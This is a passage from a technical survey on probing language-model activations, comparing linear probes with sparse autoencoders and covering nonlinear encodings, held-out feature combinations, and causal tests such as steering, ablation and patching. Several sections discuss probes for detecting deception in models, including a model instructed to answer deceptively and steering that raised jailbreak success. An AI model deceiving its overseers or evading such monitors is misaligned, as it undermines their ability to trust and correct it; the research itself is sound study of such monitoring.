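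The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect both on new prompts of the same kind as the training data and on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. A probe on any single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. Sparse probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap, and those on about 20 did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the sparse probes and the linear probe. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also generalized worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

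The latents still helped improve the experiment. One of the latents that best separated the classes responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main tests. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned the same shortcuts.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment doesn't test whether an autoencoder has found the network's features. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalize better, because a concept chosen by researchers may depend on many of the network's features. That is a good reason not to judge autoencoders in general by this experiment. But it doesn't explain why a probe on the reconstruction did worse, since that probe could use every latent.

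Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found a less consistent pattern for answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available. They searched about 131,000 sparse autoencoder latents for those that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. At layer 31 of Gemma 2, the best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, and linear probes were about 90% accurate.

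They then tested the same latents and probes on other kinds of question. The latents' performance ranged from near chance to better than the linear probe's, depending on the latent and the dataset. Some latents matched the probe on IDK, a dataset similar to SQuAD. Some also did well on questions about whether the model knew a celebrity's age, where the probe did badly. Several latents and the probe could tell whether an equation had enough information to solve, but the latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

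At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found other latents that worked for celebrities, equations and yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. A researcher with only SQuAD labels would have had no obvious way to find them. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but the combination didn't transfer better than the best single latent.

### Three explanations for the gap

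The simplest explanation is that the network represents the feature in one direction but the autoencoder has no separate latent for it. Absorption is one cause. Another may be that an autoencoder computes all its latents in a single step instead of searching for the best sparse combination for each input.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that autoencoders can miss real features. It uses artificial activations in which each feature has its own known direction. Logistic probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. A poorly defined concept can't explain this gap, because the features were built into the data.

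Alternatively, the network may have no direction for the concept, and the probe may be combining many weak correlates. A probe for harmful intent might add small amounts of evidence from words about weapons, secrecy and haste. If 100 such features vary independently within each class and each has a d′ of 0.3, any one of them alone gives only 56% accuracy. Their squared separations add, so a probe that uses all 100 has a d′ of 3 and is 93% accurate. An autoencoder could represent every one of these features perfectly and still have no latent for harmful intent.

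The concept may also cover several distinct features. Fraud, violence and malware are all harmful, but a network could represent them separately, with no shared direction for harm. A latent for fraud would then have low recall as a detector of harmful intent even if it detected fraud perfectly.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training sparse probes on 1, 5, 20 and all latents, and comparing each with a probe on the original activations. The table gives the expected accuracies in four idealized cases where half the test inputs contain the concept. In the first two cases, the latents give no false alarms.

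| What the latents contain | 1 latent | 5 latents | 20 latents | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One main latent, with 15 others each absorbing 2% of cases | 85% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Five separate features, each covering a fifth of cases | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 independent weak correlates, each with a d′ of 0.3 | 56% | 63% | 75% | 93% |
| No trace of the feature | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

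If a probe on one latent achieves most of the accuracy, that suggests the autoencoder has mostly found the feature. A sharp rise in accuracy over the first few latents suggests that the autoencoder has split the feature or that the concept has several parts. A slow rise that continues past 20 latents suggests that the probe is combining latents that only correlate with the feature. If even a probe on all the latents is much less accurate than one on the original activations, the autoencoder has probably lost information. For this comparison, the probe on all latents needs enough data and regularization, because a dictionary can have far more latents than the activation has entries.

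The errors can also help identify the cause of the disagreement. With absorption, the misses should concentrate on particular words, each of which activates its own latent that is slightly aligned with the probe's direction. If the concept has several parts, a probe on too few latents should miss whole categories, such as every request about malware. With pooled correlates, the errors should be scattered across many kinds of input, and probes trained on different datasets may use different latents.

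The accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether the network has several features or the autoencoder has split one. Leaving a category out of the ordinary probe's training data can help distinguish the two. A probe trained on fraud and violence should still detect malware if all three share a direction for harm, but it would be at chance if their directions were perpendicular and they had nothing else in common. The first-letter probes passed a test of this kind, in which Chanin and colleagues scored them on tokens outside the training set.

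Single latents failed on harmful intent but five together did much better, which looks more like several features than 100 equally weak correlates. But the reconstruction result shows that lost information also contributed, and the drop on unfamiliar jailbreaks suggests that some of the chosen latents were specific to the training data. Answerability also looks more like several features than one, because different latents worked on different datasets and the linear probes transferred unevenly too. An autoencoder that splits a general feature by subject could produce a similar pattern of latents, but that wouldn't explain the probes' uneven transfer.

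These comparisons need controls, because sparse probes can do well without a meaningful dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder vectors were frozen at random values. Probes using five latents performed only 3–8% worse on the frozen versions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a probe on 20 randomly chosen active latents as a baseline. It also reselects the latents within each cross-validation fold of the training data, to avoid the same bias that comes from choosing a layer on the test data.

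A latent that classifies well may be responding to something other than the intended feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found one with an AUC of 0.82 for distinguishing AI-written from human-written text, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. On unrelated text, the ordinary probe's highest outputs were also on punctuation, which showed that it had learned the same shortcut.

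Sometimes a probe and a latent disagree because the labels are wrong. Another latent, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability. Many of the sentences on which it differed from the labels looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. That may overstate the error rate, since an earlier check with human judges found 13% disagreement. On the sentences where the models' majority label differed from the original, the single latent was more accurate than either a 128-latent probe or logistic regression on the activations, both of which had learned from the faulty labels.

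## Nonlinear encodings and unfamiliar feature combinations

The low probe scores discussed so far came from weak features, overlap with other features, too little training data or faulty labels. A linear probe can also score at chance on a feature that the activation completely determines, if no flat boundary separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. Even a probe that fits its training data perfectly can fail when familiar features appear in a new combination.

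### Parity of two bits

Suppose two entries of an activation hold independent bits X and Y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, plus a little noise. The feature is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) for both values of XOR, so δ is zero and every probe vector has a d′ of zero. The AUC is exactly 0.5 for any weights.

A linear classifier can be 75% accurate on XOR without reading it in any useful sense, since a line that cuts off the corner where both bits are 0 classifies three of the four combinations correctly. Logistic regression wouldn't find that line, because weights of zero fit the data best.

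A linear probe can compute XOR from two bits if it is also given their product, because XOR = X + Y − 2XY. A small network with one hidden layer can also compute XOR, using either pair of neurons described earlier. Because this second probe computes XOR itself, its success shows that the activation contains the necessary information, but not whether the probed model computed XOR.

The Othello model described earlier comes close to this case. Linear probes read a disc's colour poorly, but were almost perfect on whether it belonged to the player about to move. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true, so colour is the parity of ownership and turn. If the network encodes ownership along one direction, a colour probe trained only on positions with Black to move should be almost perfect on those positions and wrong almost every time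 when White is to move.

### Days on a circle

Lee and colleagues list several features that language models represent along curves. Studies have found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit additions arranged in spirals in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B.

Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle, without noise, and a linear regression predicts the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. Its R² is 0.66, and more data won't raise it. The regression predicts about 3 for Monday and about 5 for Sunday, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

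Linear classifiers can answer some questions about the same activations but not others. A straight line can separate any single day, or any run of consecutive days, from the rest, so a linear probe can detect Wednesday or the weekend. But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

Researchers can recover the day of the week by training one linear regression to predict the cosine of its angle and another to predict the sine, then calculating the angle from the two outputs. Only the last step is nonlinear. They first have to suspect that the feature is cyclic, which they can check by plotting the seven class means along their two main directions of variation.

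### A change in variance but not in mean

Suppose a network represents the sentiment of a review along one direction, with praise at one end and criticism at the other, and researchers want to know whether a review is opinionated. If praise and criticism are equally common and equally strong, the activations for opinionated reviews have the same average as those for neutral reviews and differ only in being more spread out.

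Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, give a general model of this. The activation is again a sum of feature directions plus noise, but each feature's value follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance can both depend on the class. They define two quantities for classes A and B,

r = ∑ₖ (μₖᴬ − μₖᴮ)vₖ and Δ = ∑ₖ (σ²ₖᴬ − σ²ₖᴮ)

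where vₖ is the direction of feature k, and μₖ and σ²ₖ are the mean and variance of its value in each class. The vector r is the same as δ. If it is zero, a linear probe has a d′ of zero however much the variances differ. The earlier result that no nonlinear decoder can beat the best linear probe on normally distributed activations doesn't apply, because it assumed the same covariance in both classes.

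Pham and colleagues multiply the activation by random weights and pass each result t through a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. This is the same as computing

(1 + s)t/2 + (1 − s)|t|/2

The absolute value |t| is larger on average when t varies more, so taking it turns a difference in variance into a difference in means. A linear probe trained on |t| can then read the feature.

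If sentiment has a standard deviation of 1 in neutral reviews and 3 in opinionated ones, every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, and the best threshold gives 62% accuracy. A threshold on the absolute value gives 74%. If ten independent directions all differ in spread this way, a linear probe is still at most 62% accurate, but a threshold on the sum of the ten squared values gives 99%.

Pham and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the class means after this transformation. The bound increases with Δ² and decreases with the squared length of r, so it is useful only when the variance gap is large compared with the difference in means. It is also uninformative when the variance gaps cancel. If one feature varies more in class A and another varies more in class B by the same amount, Δ is zero, although a reader that squares each value separately could still distinguish the classes.

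The paper is about steering, not probing. In its language model experiments, steering vectors computed after the transformation work somewhat better, for example raising the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemma-2-9B by 6%. These results are consistent with variance-only features in language models, but they don't identify one.

Two-bit parity also fits this description, since the bits always agree in one class and always disagree in the other, which gives the classes different covariances. Four-bit parity doesn't, because its classes have the same covariance as well as the same mean. A probe limited to squares and products of two entries would therefore perform at chance on it.

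### How superposition bends a boundary

Superposition can make a boundary nonlinear even when every feature adds its own vector to the activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) shows this with three features in two dimensions. Each feature has a value from 0 to 1, and at most two are active at once. The probe has to detect whether the first feature's value, z₁, is above 0.5. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

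In one example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart, and the representation vectors are (2, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The probe vector (0.5, 0.29) gives outputs of 1, 0 and −0.5 for the three features. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe makes no errors on the training data.

| Active features | Probe output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | z₁ | 100% |
| 2 and 3 (training) | −z₃/2 | 100% |
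| 1 and 3 (held out) | z₁ − z₃/2 | 75% |

During training, interference from feature 3 only lowers outputs that are already below the threshold, so nothing penalizes it. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the same interference makes the probe miss half the cases it should detect, though the probe gives no false alarms.

No single straight line can serve as the boundary for all three pairs of features. The boundary has to run parallel to feature 2's vector when features 1 and 2 are active, and parallel to feature 3's vector when features 1 and 3 are active. This boundary, z₁ = 0.5, is a plane in the space of the three features, but it becomes a line with a corner when projected into two dimensions.

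Most of the drop to 75% comes from the combination missing from training, and only about 6 points come from the corner in the boundary. A probe trained on all three pairs could use the vector (0.5, 0) with a threshold of 0.375, which would be 94% accurate on each of the two pairs that include feature 1 and 100% accurate on the third. Even without retraining, lowering the original probe's threshold to 0.25 would raise its accuracy on the held-out pair to 88%.

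A nonlinear probe can recover all three values exactly. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair of features, so the sector an activation falls in shows which two are active. Their values then follow from two equations with two unknowns.

The damage depends on the angles. If φ is the angle between the first and second vectors and θ the angle between the first and third, the held-out accuracy is

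1 − sin(φ + θ − 180°)/(4 sin φ) when φ + θ/2 is at most 180°, and

1/2 + sin φ/(4 sin(φ + θ − 180°)) otherwise.

Two angles of 100 degrees give 91%, and two of 150 degrees give 64%. (The paper prints the condition the other way round, which can't be right, since two angles of 100 degrees would then give 122%.)

### Larger experiments with held-out combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated the test with 50 to 10,000 artificial features, usually with 10 active at a time, and used random directions to compress them into fewer dimensions. The label was again whether the first feature's value was above 0.5. In training, the first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list, while inputs without it could contain any features. In the held-out test, the first feature was always active and all the other active features came from the second half.

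This split is harsh because any active feature from the second half is perfect evidence in the training data that the first feature is absent, and every test input contains such features.

They compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders and with sparse coding, which searches separately for each activation to find a few directions that add up to it. The search algorithm, FISTA, needs a dictionary of directions. They gave the "oracle" version the true dictionary, while another version, DL-FISTA, had to learn one from the activations. They trained the same kind of logistic classifier on each method's output.

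The oracle was about 97% accurate on held-out combinations at every size, so the activations still contained the information. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached 92% and the linear probe 83%. Sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform the linear probe. With more features, DL-FISTA fell behind the probe because it could no longer learn a good dictionary.

More training data of the same kind didn't fix the linear probe's low accuracy. In a test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA was 88% accurate with at least 1,000 examples, compared with 68% for the probe. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the probe at every sample size up to 100,000.

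A sparse autoencoder can fail because its decoder vectors point in the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They measured recovery by the average correlation between each true feature and its best match among the recovered ones. This correlation was about 0.15–0.4 with either encoder, while DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, reached about 0.75–0.95. Correcting the lengths of the decoder vectors made no difference either, so the main fault is in their directions.

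With 100 features, the directions DL-FISTA learned had an average cosine above 0.9 with the true ones. The TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, reached 0.93, but the other autoencoders' directions were much further off. With 5,000 features, every method that had to learn its dictionary reached only about 0.2–0.35. The encoders were also poor at that size. When 10 features were active, one standard autoencoder activated about 120 latents, of which roughly one was correct.

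Vompa offers a different explanation, that a standard autoencoder's one-step encoder has much the same limits as a linear readout, so it can't handle dense superposition. The experiment with replaced encoders counts against this as the main cause here, because an encoder without those limits did hardly better on the same dictionary. The encoder's limits could still matter once the dictionary is good.

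Making an encoder more flexible doesn't solve the problem either. In the three-feature example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an autoencoder's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The autoencoder then reconstructed the pairs from training almost perfectly, but it represented every example of the new pair as one of those pairs.

They also compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs, taken from the corrected version of the paper.

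| Method | Pythia-70M, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was 0.17 points in both models, which on Pythia is about the size of the variation between runs. More importantly, these tasks don't hold out any combination of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that the results are evidence only that sparse coding is practical on real activations, and that nobody has yet built a public test of held-out combinations in natural text.

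### Where 920 and 20,000 dimensions come from

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue from theory that linear probes are inadequate. They say that for a million features with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so that a typical 4,096 is enough for the first but far too few for the second. The two numbers are the values of

k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k)

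for k = 100 and m = 1,000,000. These expressions describe how the number of dimensions grows. Each should be multiplied by a constant, which the paper has set to 1.

The 920 comes from a theorem about when a nonlinear search can exactly recover every input with up to 100 active features. Some multiple of 920 dimensions is enough if there is no noise and the dictionary is known and well chosen. In the paper's simulations the multiple was about 2, which gives about 1,840 dimensions, well below 4,096.

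The figure of 20,000 comes from the lower bound by Garg and colleagues for linear probes that must read every feature to within a set error on every possible input. Their theorem doesn't establish this figure for a million features, because it applies only if the permitted error is greater than √5 × k^(3/2)/√m, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number. With 100 active features out of a million, that threshold is about 2.2. Features in the theorem have values between −1 and 1, so a probe that always answered 0 would never be wrong by more than 1. For a permitted error of 0.5 with 100 active features, the theorem applies only if there are more than 20 million features in total.

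Even where the lower bound applies, it concerns the worst possible input, so accuracy on typical inputs can still be as high as estimated earlier. The held-out experiments are better evidence against linear probes than this calculation.

### Language-model probes that reverse

Probes on language models also fail when the data changes, sometimes scoring well below chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B using several datasets. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, but a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on a dataset of five other types of truth.

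With an AUC of 0.28, the information is still there, because reversing the probe's sign would raise the AUC to 0.72. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so the activations contained a direction that worked for all of them. The narrow training data wasn't enough to find it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared two truth probes, one refitted for a particular prompt and one left unchanged. Both were perfect on held-out examples in which the model complied with its instructions, but when both were tested on the same new trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. The paper notes that a score below chance can lead people to conclude that a model has learned to hide what it knows, and someone who had run only the refitted probe might have concluded this.

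A probe's classifications can also reverse within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a logistic probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe then classified false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual.

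The probe may have been reading which answer the model was expected to give. The expected answer normally matches the facts, but not on opposite day, just as ownership and colour match in Othello only when Black is to move. So the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that worked in both settings. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which a model talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe still read general science questions correctly, but its readings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

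Adding one missing combination to the training data fixed the probe's errors on that combination but not on the next unfamiliar one. In this case, it is also unclear whether the probe was wrong, since the model may have changed what it represented as factual and the probe may have read that change correctly.

### What to do about a low score

When a linear probe scores badly, researchers can work through four checks, starting with the cheapest.

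1. Add training data and plot the learning curve. If held-out accuracy is still rising, the score is too early to interpret. Variety can matter as much as quantity. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the failures of deception probes on Gemma 3 models to narrow training data, and probes trained on a range of writing styles had an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. A curve that levels off at a low score points to one of the other causes.

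2. Try other layers and tokens, choosing between them on separate data. A later layer may have computed a parity that an earlier one holds only as separate bits. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, factuality became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network.

3. Train a nonlinear probe with the same controls. It is best to begin with the smallest change that fits the suspected encoding, such as sine and cosine targets for a cyclic feature or squared values for a difference in variance. A full set of squares and products would add about 8.4 million inputs for an activation with 4,096 entries, but only 1,275 if researchers first reduce it to 50 directions. Controls matter more here because nonlinear probes memorize more easily than linear ones. If the nonlinear probe does just as well on an untrained network or on the raw input, it is probably computing the feature itself.

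4. Test the linear and nonlinear probes on combinations deliberately left out of training, even if one of them now scores well. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the probe's output has reversed. A high AUC with low accuracy means that the threshold has moved. Otherwise, retrain on all the combinations. If the linear probe recovers, as it did from 75% to 94% in the three-feature example, the training data was mostly to blame. If a gap remains that a nonlinear reader can close, the boundary is probably bent.

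A feature that fails every check may still be present in a form that none of these methods can read. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, for instance, no method could recover most of the 5,000 features without the true dictionary, although the oracle showed that the activations contained them.

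## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a feature easily even when the feature doesn't affect anything the model does. Suppose a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights u. When the feature shifts the activation by δ, the sum changes by u·δ. For a given δ, the weights u can take almost any values, and so can the within-class covariance Σ, which limits how well a probe can read the feature. Readout strength, encoding strength and effect on the output can therefore be high or low in any combination.

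*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020) gave an early example of a readable but useless feature. According to Ivanova and colleagues, probes could decode a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half the inputs of a synthetic dataset. The table lists this and the other main mismatches, with examples mostly from earlier sections.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
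| Readable but unused | The property inserted at random |
| Used but unreadable | The XOR of two bits in an early layer, when later layers compute it and output it |
| Strongly encoded but with little effect | Features along the highest-variance directions in the final layer of GPT-2 models |
| Weakly encoded but readable and essential | Parity in the bit-string network, which explained about 5% of the variance but determined one of the two outputs |
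| Strongly encoded but hard to read | A shift of 4σ that overlaps with a much larger competitor |

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the input, pushing the activation in some direction, removing the feature from the activation, or replacing it with an activation from another input.

### Changing the input

The easiest test is to edit the input so that only the feature changes, then run the same probe on the new activation. For a probe that detects French, researchers could translate an English recipe into French. If the probe's output changes accordingly, the probe isn't relying on the topic or anything else that stayed the same. If it doesn't, the probe was probably reading something that usually accompanies the feature. As a control, researchers can make an edit of similar size that preserves the feature, such as a paraphrase, which should barely change the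 output. Refitting the probe would invalidate the test, because a new probe could learn whatever distinguishes the edited inputs.

A positive result shows that the probe reads the right feature, but not that the model uses it. The same edit gives a first indication of whether it does. If the model behaves the same way after the feature changes, it probably isn't using the feature for that task.

### Pushing the activation

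In the second test, steering, researchers add a vector to the activation while the model runs. If adding the vector moves the output one way and subtracting it moves it the other, later layers respond to that direction. A failure is harder to interpret, because researchers may have chosen the wrong vector, layer or scale.

The main control is to add a random vector of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations disrupts a network. Researchers should also check outputs unrelated to the feature. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out that when features are in superposition, adding a vector along one feature's direction also disturbs others. It found that adding fixed vectors didn't correct failures that probes could read in medical language models.

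Researchers often push activations along the probe vector, which can fail where pushing along the representation vector would work. In the earlier example of a filter and a pattern, the representation vector is (3, 0), but the probe's weights are (1, 2) because the second measurement helps cancel noise. Adding either (3, 0) or (0.6, 1.2) raises the probe's output by 3. If the later layer reads only the first measurement, the push along the probe vector has a fifth of the effect of the other push. It also moves the second measurement by about three standard deviations, to a value the network rarely produces.

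Suppose a later layer reads the activation along δ, the shift that the feature normally causes. If a push along the probe vector changes the probe's output by the full natural amount, its effect on the later layer is the natural effect multiplied by the squared cosine between the probe vector and δ. At a cosine of 0.1, the later layer receives 1% of the usual signal.

Pushing along the probe vector works well if the later layer cancels noise in the same way as the probe. The push then has the same effect on that layer as a push along δ that is more than twice as long. Researchers can't tell in advance whether the layer does this. Until they have also tried pushing along δ, a failed push along the probe vector is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

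When a push has no effect, making it much larger can give a misleading result. Most transformers rescale an activation before each layer reads it, so adding a very long vector shrinks the rest of the activation. A change in the output may then show only how the network handles activations it never normally produces. It is safer to start with a push the size of δ, increase it gradually, and report the size at which the output first changes.

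### Two studies of robot-control models

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The paper distinguishes three properties. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe reads it correctly on new inputs like those it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, is still correct after a counterfactual change to the input. It is steerable if shifting the activation until the probe outputs a new value makes the model act as if that value were true.

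The researchers tested a single feature, task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's time remaining. A probe at layer 0 had an R² of 0.95, but its output barely changed when they changed the object named in the instruction, say from a pear to an apple. They then trained a second probe, at layer 10, on examples that included changed instructions, which they labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the change, though its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33. Because its training data included changed instructions, it doesn't meet the paper's definition of strong decodability.

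Bhardwaj and colleagues tested steering by pushing the layer-0 activation along the layer-0 probe vector, aiming to advance the task by 20%. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions remained far from those 20% later in the demonstrations. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable but not steerable, although the two results come from different probes at different layers. They acknowledge that they tried only one direction, layer and size of push.

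The robot's behaviour gives a clearer example of information the model doesn't use. In all 10 runs with a changed instruction, the robot still reached for the original fruit, even though the layer-10 probe responded to the change.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues had more success with pushes along probe vectors. They trained probes on four robot-control models, including π0.5. The table combines their results with those for task progress.

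| Feature | Probe on ordinary inputs | Change to the input | Push along the probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress, layer 0 | R² of 0.95 | Output barely changed | No lasting effect |
| Task progress, layer 10 | R² of 0.33 | Output changed, after training on such cases | No test |
| Arm position | R² of 0.81–1.00 | No test | No test |
| Arm orientation | R² of 0.53–0.99 | No test | No test |
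| Movement and rotation commands | Lower R² than position and orientation | No test | Commands changed in step with the push |
| Gripper command | Accuracy varied between models | No test | Less regular change |
| Way of grasping an object | No score given | No test | Preferred grasp rose from 14–28% of runs to 73–74% |
| Choice of object | No score given | No test | Safer object rose from 48–52% of runs to 100% |

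The movement commands were harder to read than the arm's position, yet pushing along their probe vectors worked. The commands are much closer to the model's output than task progress is. Progress summarizes what the cameras show, so a push that changes only the summary leaves it inconsistent with the rest of the activation. That may be why the push on progress failed, although neither study tested this.

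Buurmeijer and colleagues used two kinds of push. A fixed push shifts every probe reading by the same amount, so some activations overshoot the target and others fall short. It also had less effect in later layers, perhaps because the activation vectors there are longer. In the experiments on grasps and objects, they calculated the smallest push that would bring each reading into a target range, and made no change if it was already there. They compared this with written prompts and another steering method, but not with random pushes of equal length. But they could choose whether the robot lifted objects higher or lower, which a general disturbance wouldn't explain.

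*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports steering directions that work in a robot model, but calls it an open challenge to find a representation suited to both probing and steering.

### Removing the feature

A third test removes the feature's linear information from the activation and measures how much the model's performance drops. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this test on the text model BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property worsened the model's word predictions.

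INLP, the usual removal method at the time, trained a probe, deleted the activation's component along the probe vector, and repeated this until new probes failed. One round is rarely enough. In the example with two measurements, deleting the component along (1, 2) lowers the accuracy of the best new probe only from 99% to 90%, because most of the difference between the class means remains. Further rounds remove more of the feature, but they also remove anything else in the same directions.

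Mean projection deletes the component along δ instead. The class means then coincide, so every linear probe has a d′ of zero after a single step. LEACE also makes the means coincide, while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared all three methods with a control that removes random directions. In two of three cases, the random removal harmed the model more than INLP did, so the harm from INLP wasn't evidence that the model needed the feature. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE. Elazar and colleagues' warning still holds, but INLP-based estimates of a feature's importance are now less convincing.

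The same paper's second control gives the model the correct value of the removed feature. If performance recovers, the removal took away little besides that feature. Recovery was better with mean projection or LEACE in all three cases.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness, which is how fully it changes the target feature, and selectivity, which is how little it changes others. It combines the two as a harmonic mean, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity. The two scores tend to conflict. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may cause more unintended damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to attribute to the feature.

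Removing a feature can also produce unusual activations, since it leaves every input halfway between two classes, where activations may never normally fall. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the feature to its opposite value instead of removing it.

If removing the direction harms the model and the controls don't, the model relied on something in that direction, though perhaps on a correlated feature. The harm doesn't show where the model uses that information. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would impair a model even if the relevant processing took place several layers later. If removal does no harm, the model may still be using a nonlinear encoding of the feature or a copy at another token.

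Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2-9B shows how much the choice of what to remove matters. The model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and the truth probe had an AUC of 0.98. They removed either the probe's whole direction or sets of 16 sparse autoencoder latents, and counted how many of the model's true-or-false answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
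|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Latents that contributed most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Latents both aligned with the probe and important to the answer by gradient | 12.1% |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Latents most important to the answer by gradient | 5.4% |
| Random latents | 0.8% |

Removing the most aligned latents had little effect, partly because alignment doesn't measure how active a latent is. The random latents are a weak control for the same reason, since most latents are inactive on any given input and removing them changes almost nothing. The third and fourth rows give a better comparison. Removing the aligned latents took away 13.9% of the activation's length, while removing the shared ones took away only 5.7% but changed twice as many answers.

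In a test of the shared latents on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 changed from false to true. Tiwari and colleagues take this to mean that the latents carry evidence for answering "true". But the model had initially answered "true" to 710 of the statements, so the rates of change, about 12% and 4%, are closer than the counts. The results also come from one layer of one model.

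Tiwari and colleagues left out a logistic probe because its most important latents depended on the regularization strength. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every strength, but only about 4 of its top 30 latents with no penalty stayed in the top 30 under the strongest penalty. Any claim about which latents a probe relies on therefore needs to hold across several penalty strengths.

### Patching in another activation

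In the fourth test, called patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in the feature, then copy an activation from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the input that the activation came from, something the model uses passes through that layer and token. Because the copied activation comes from a real run, patching avoids the worst problems of large pushes, but the copy may be inconsistent with the other activations in its new run.

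Copying the whole activation transfers every difference between the two inputs, not just the difference in the feature. As a control, researchers can copy from an input that has the same feature value as the original but differs in other ways. They can also copy only the component along δ, which tests the direction itself. If patching doesn't change the output, the information may be reaching it through other tokens, so the next step is to patch several tokens at once.

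Patching can succeed where steering fails. In a synthetic task, *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used patching, or transplanting an activation, to find a place in the network that affects the output. Stronger steering along linear directions there moved the output steadily further, but never far enough. Failed steering therefore doesn't show that the model makes no use of the activation there.

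### Latents that never activate

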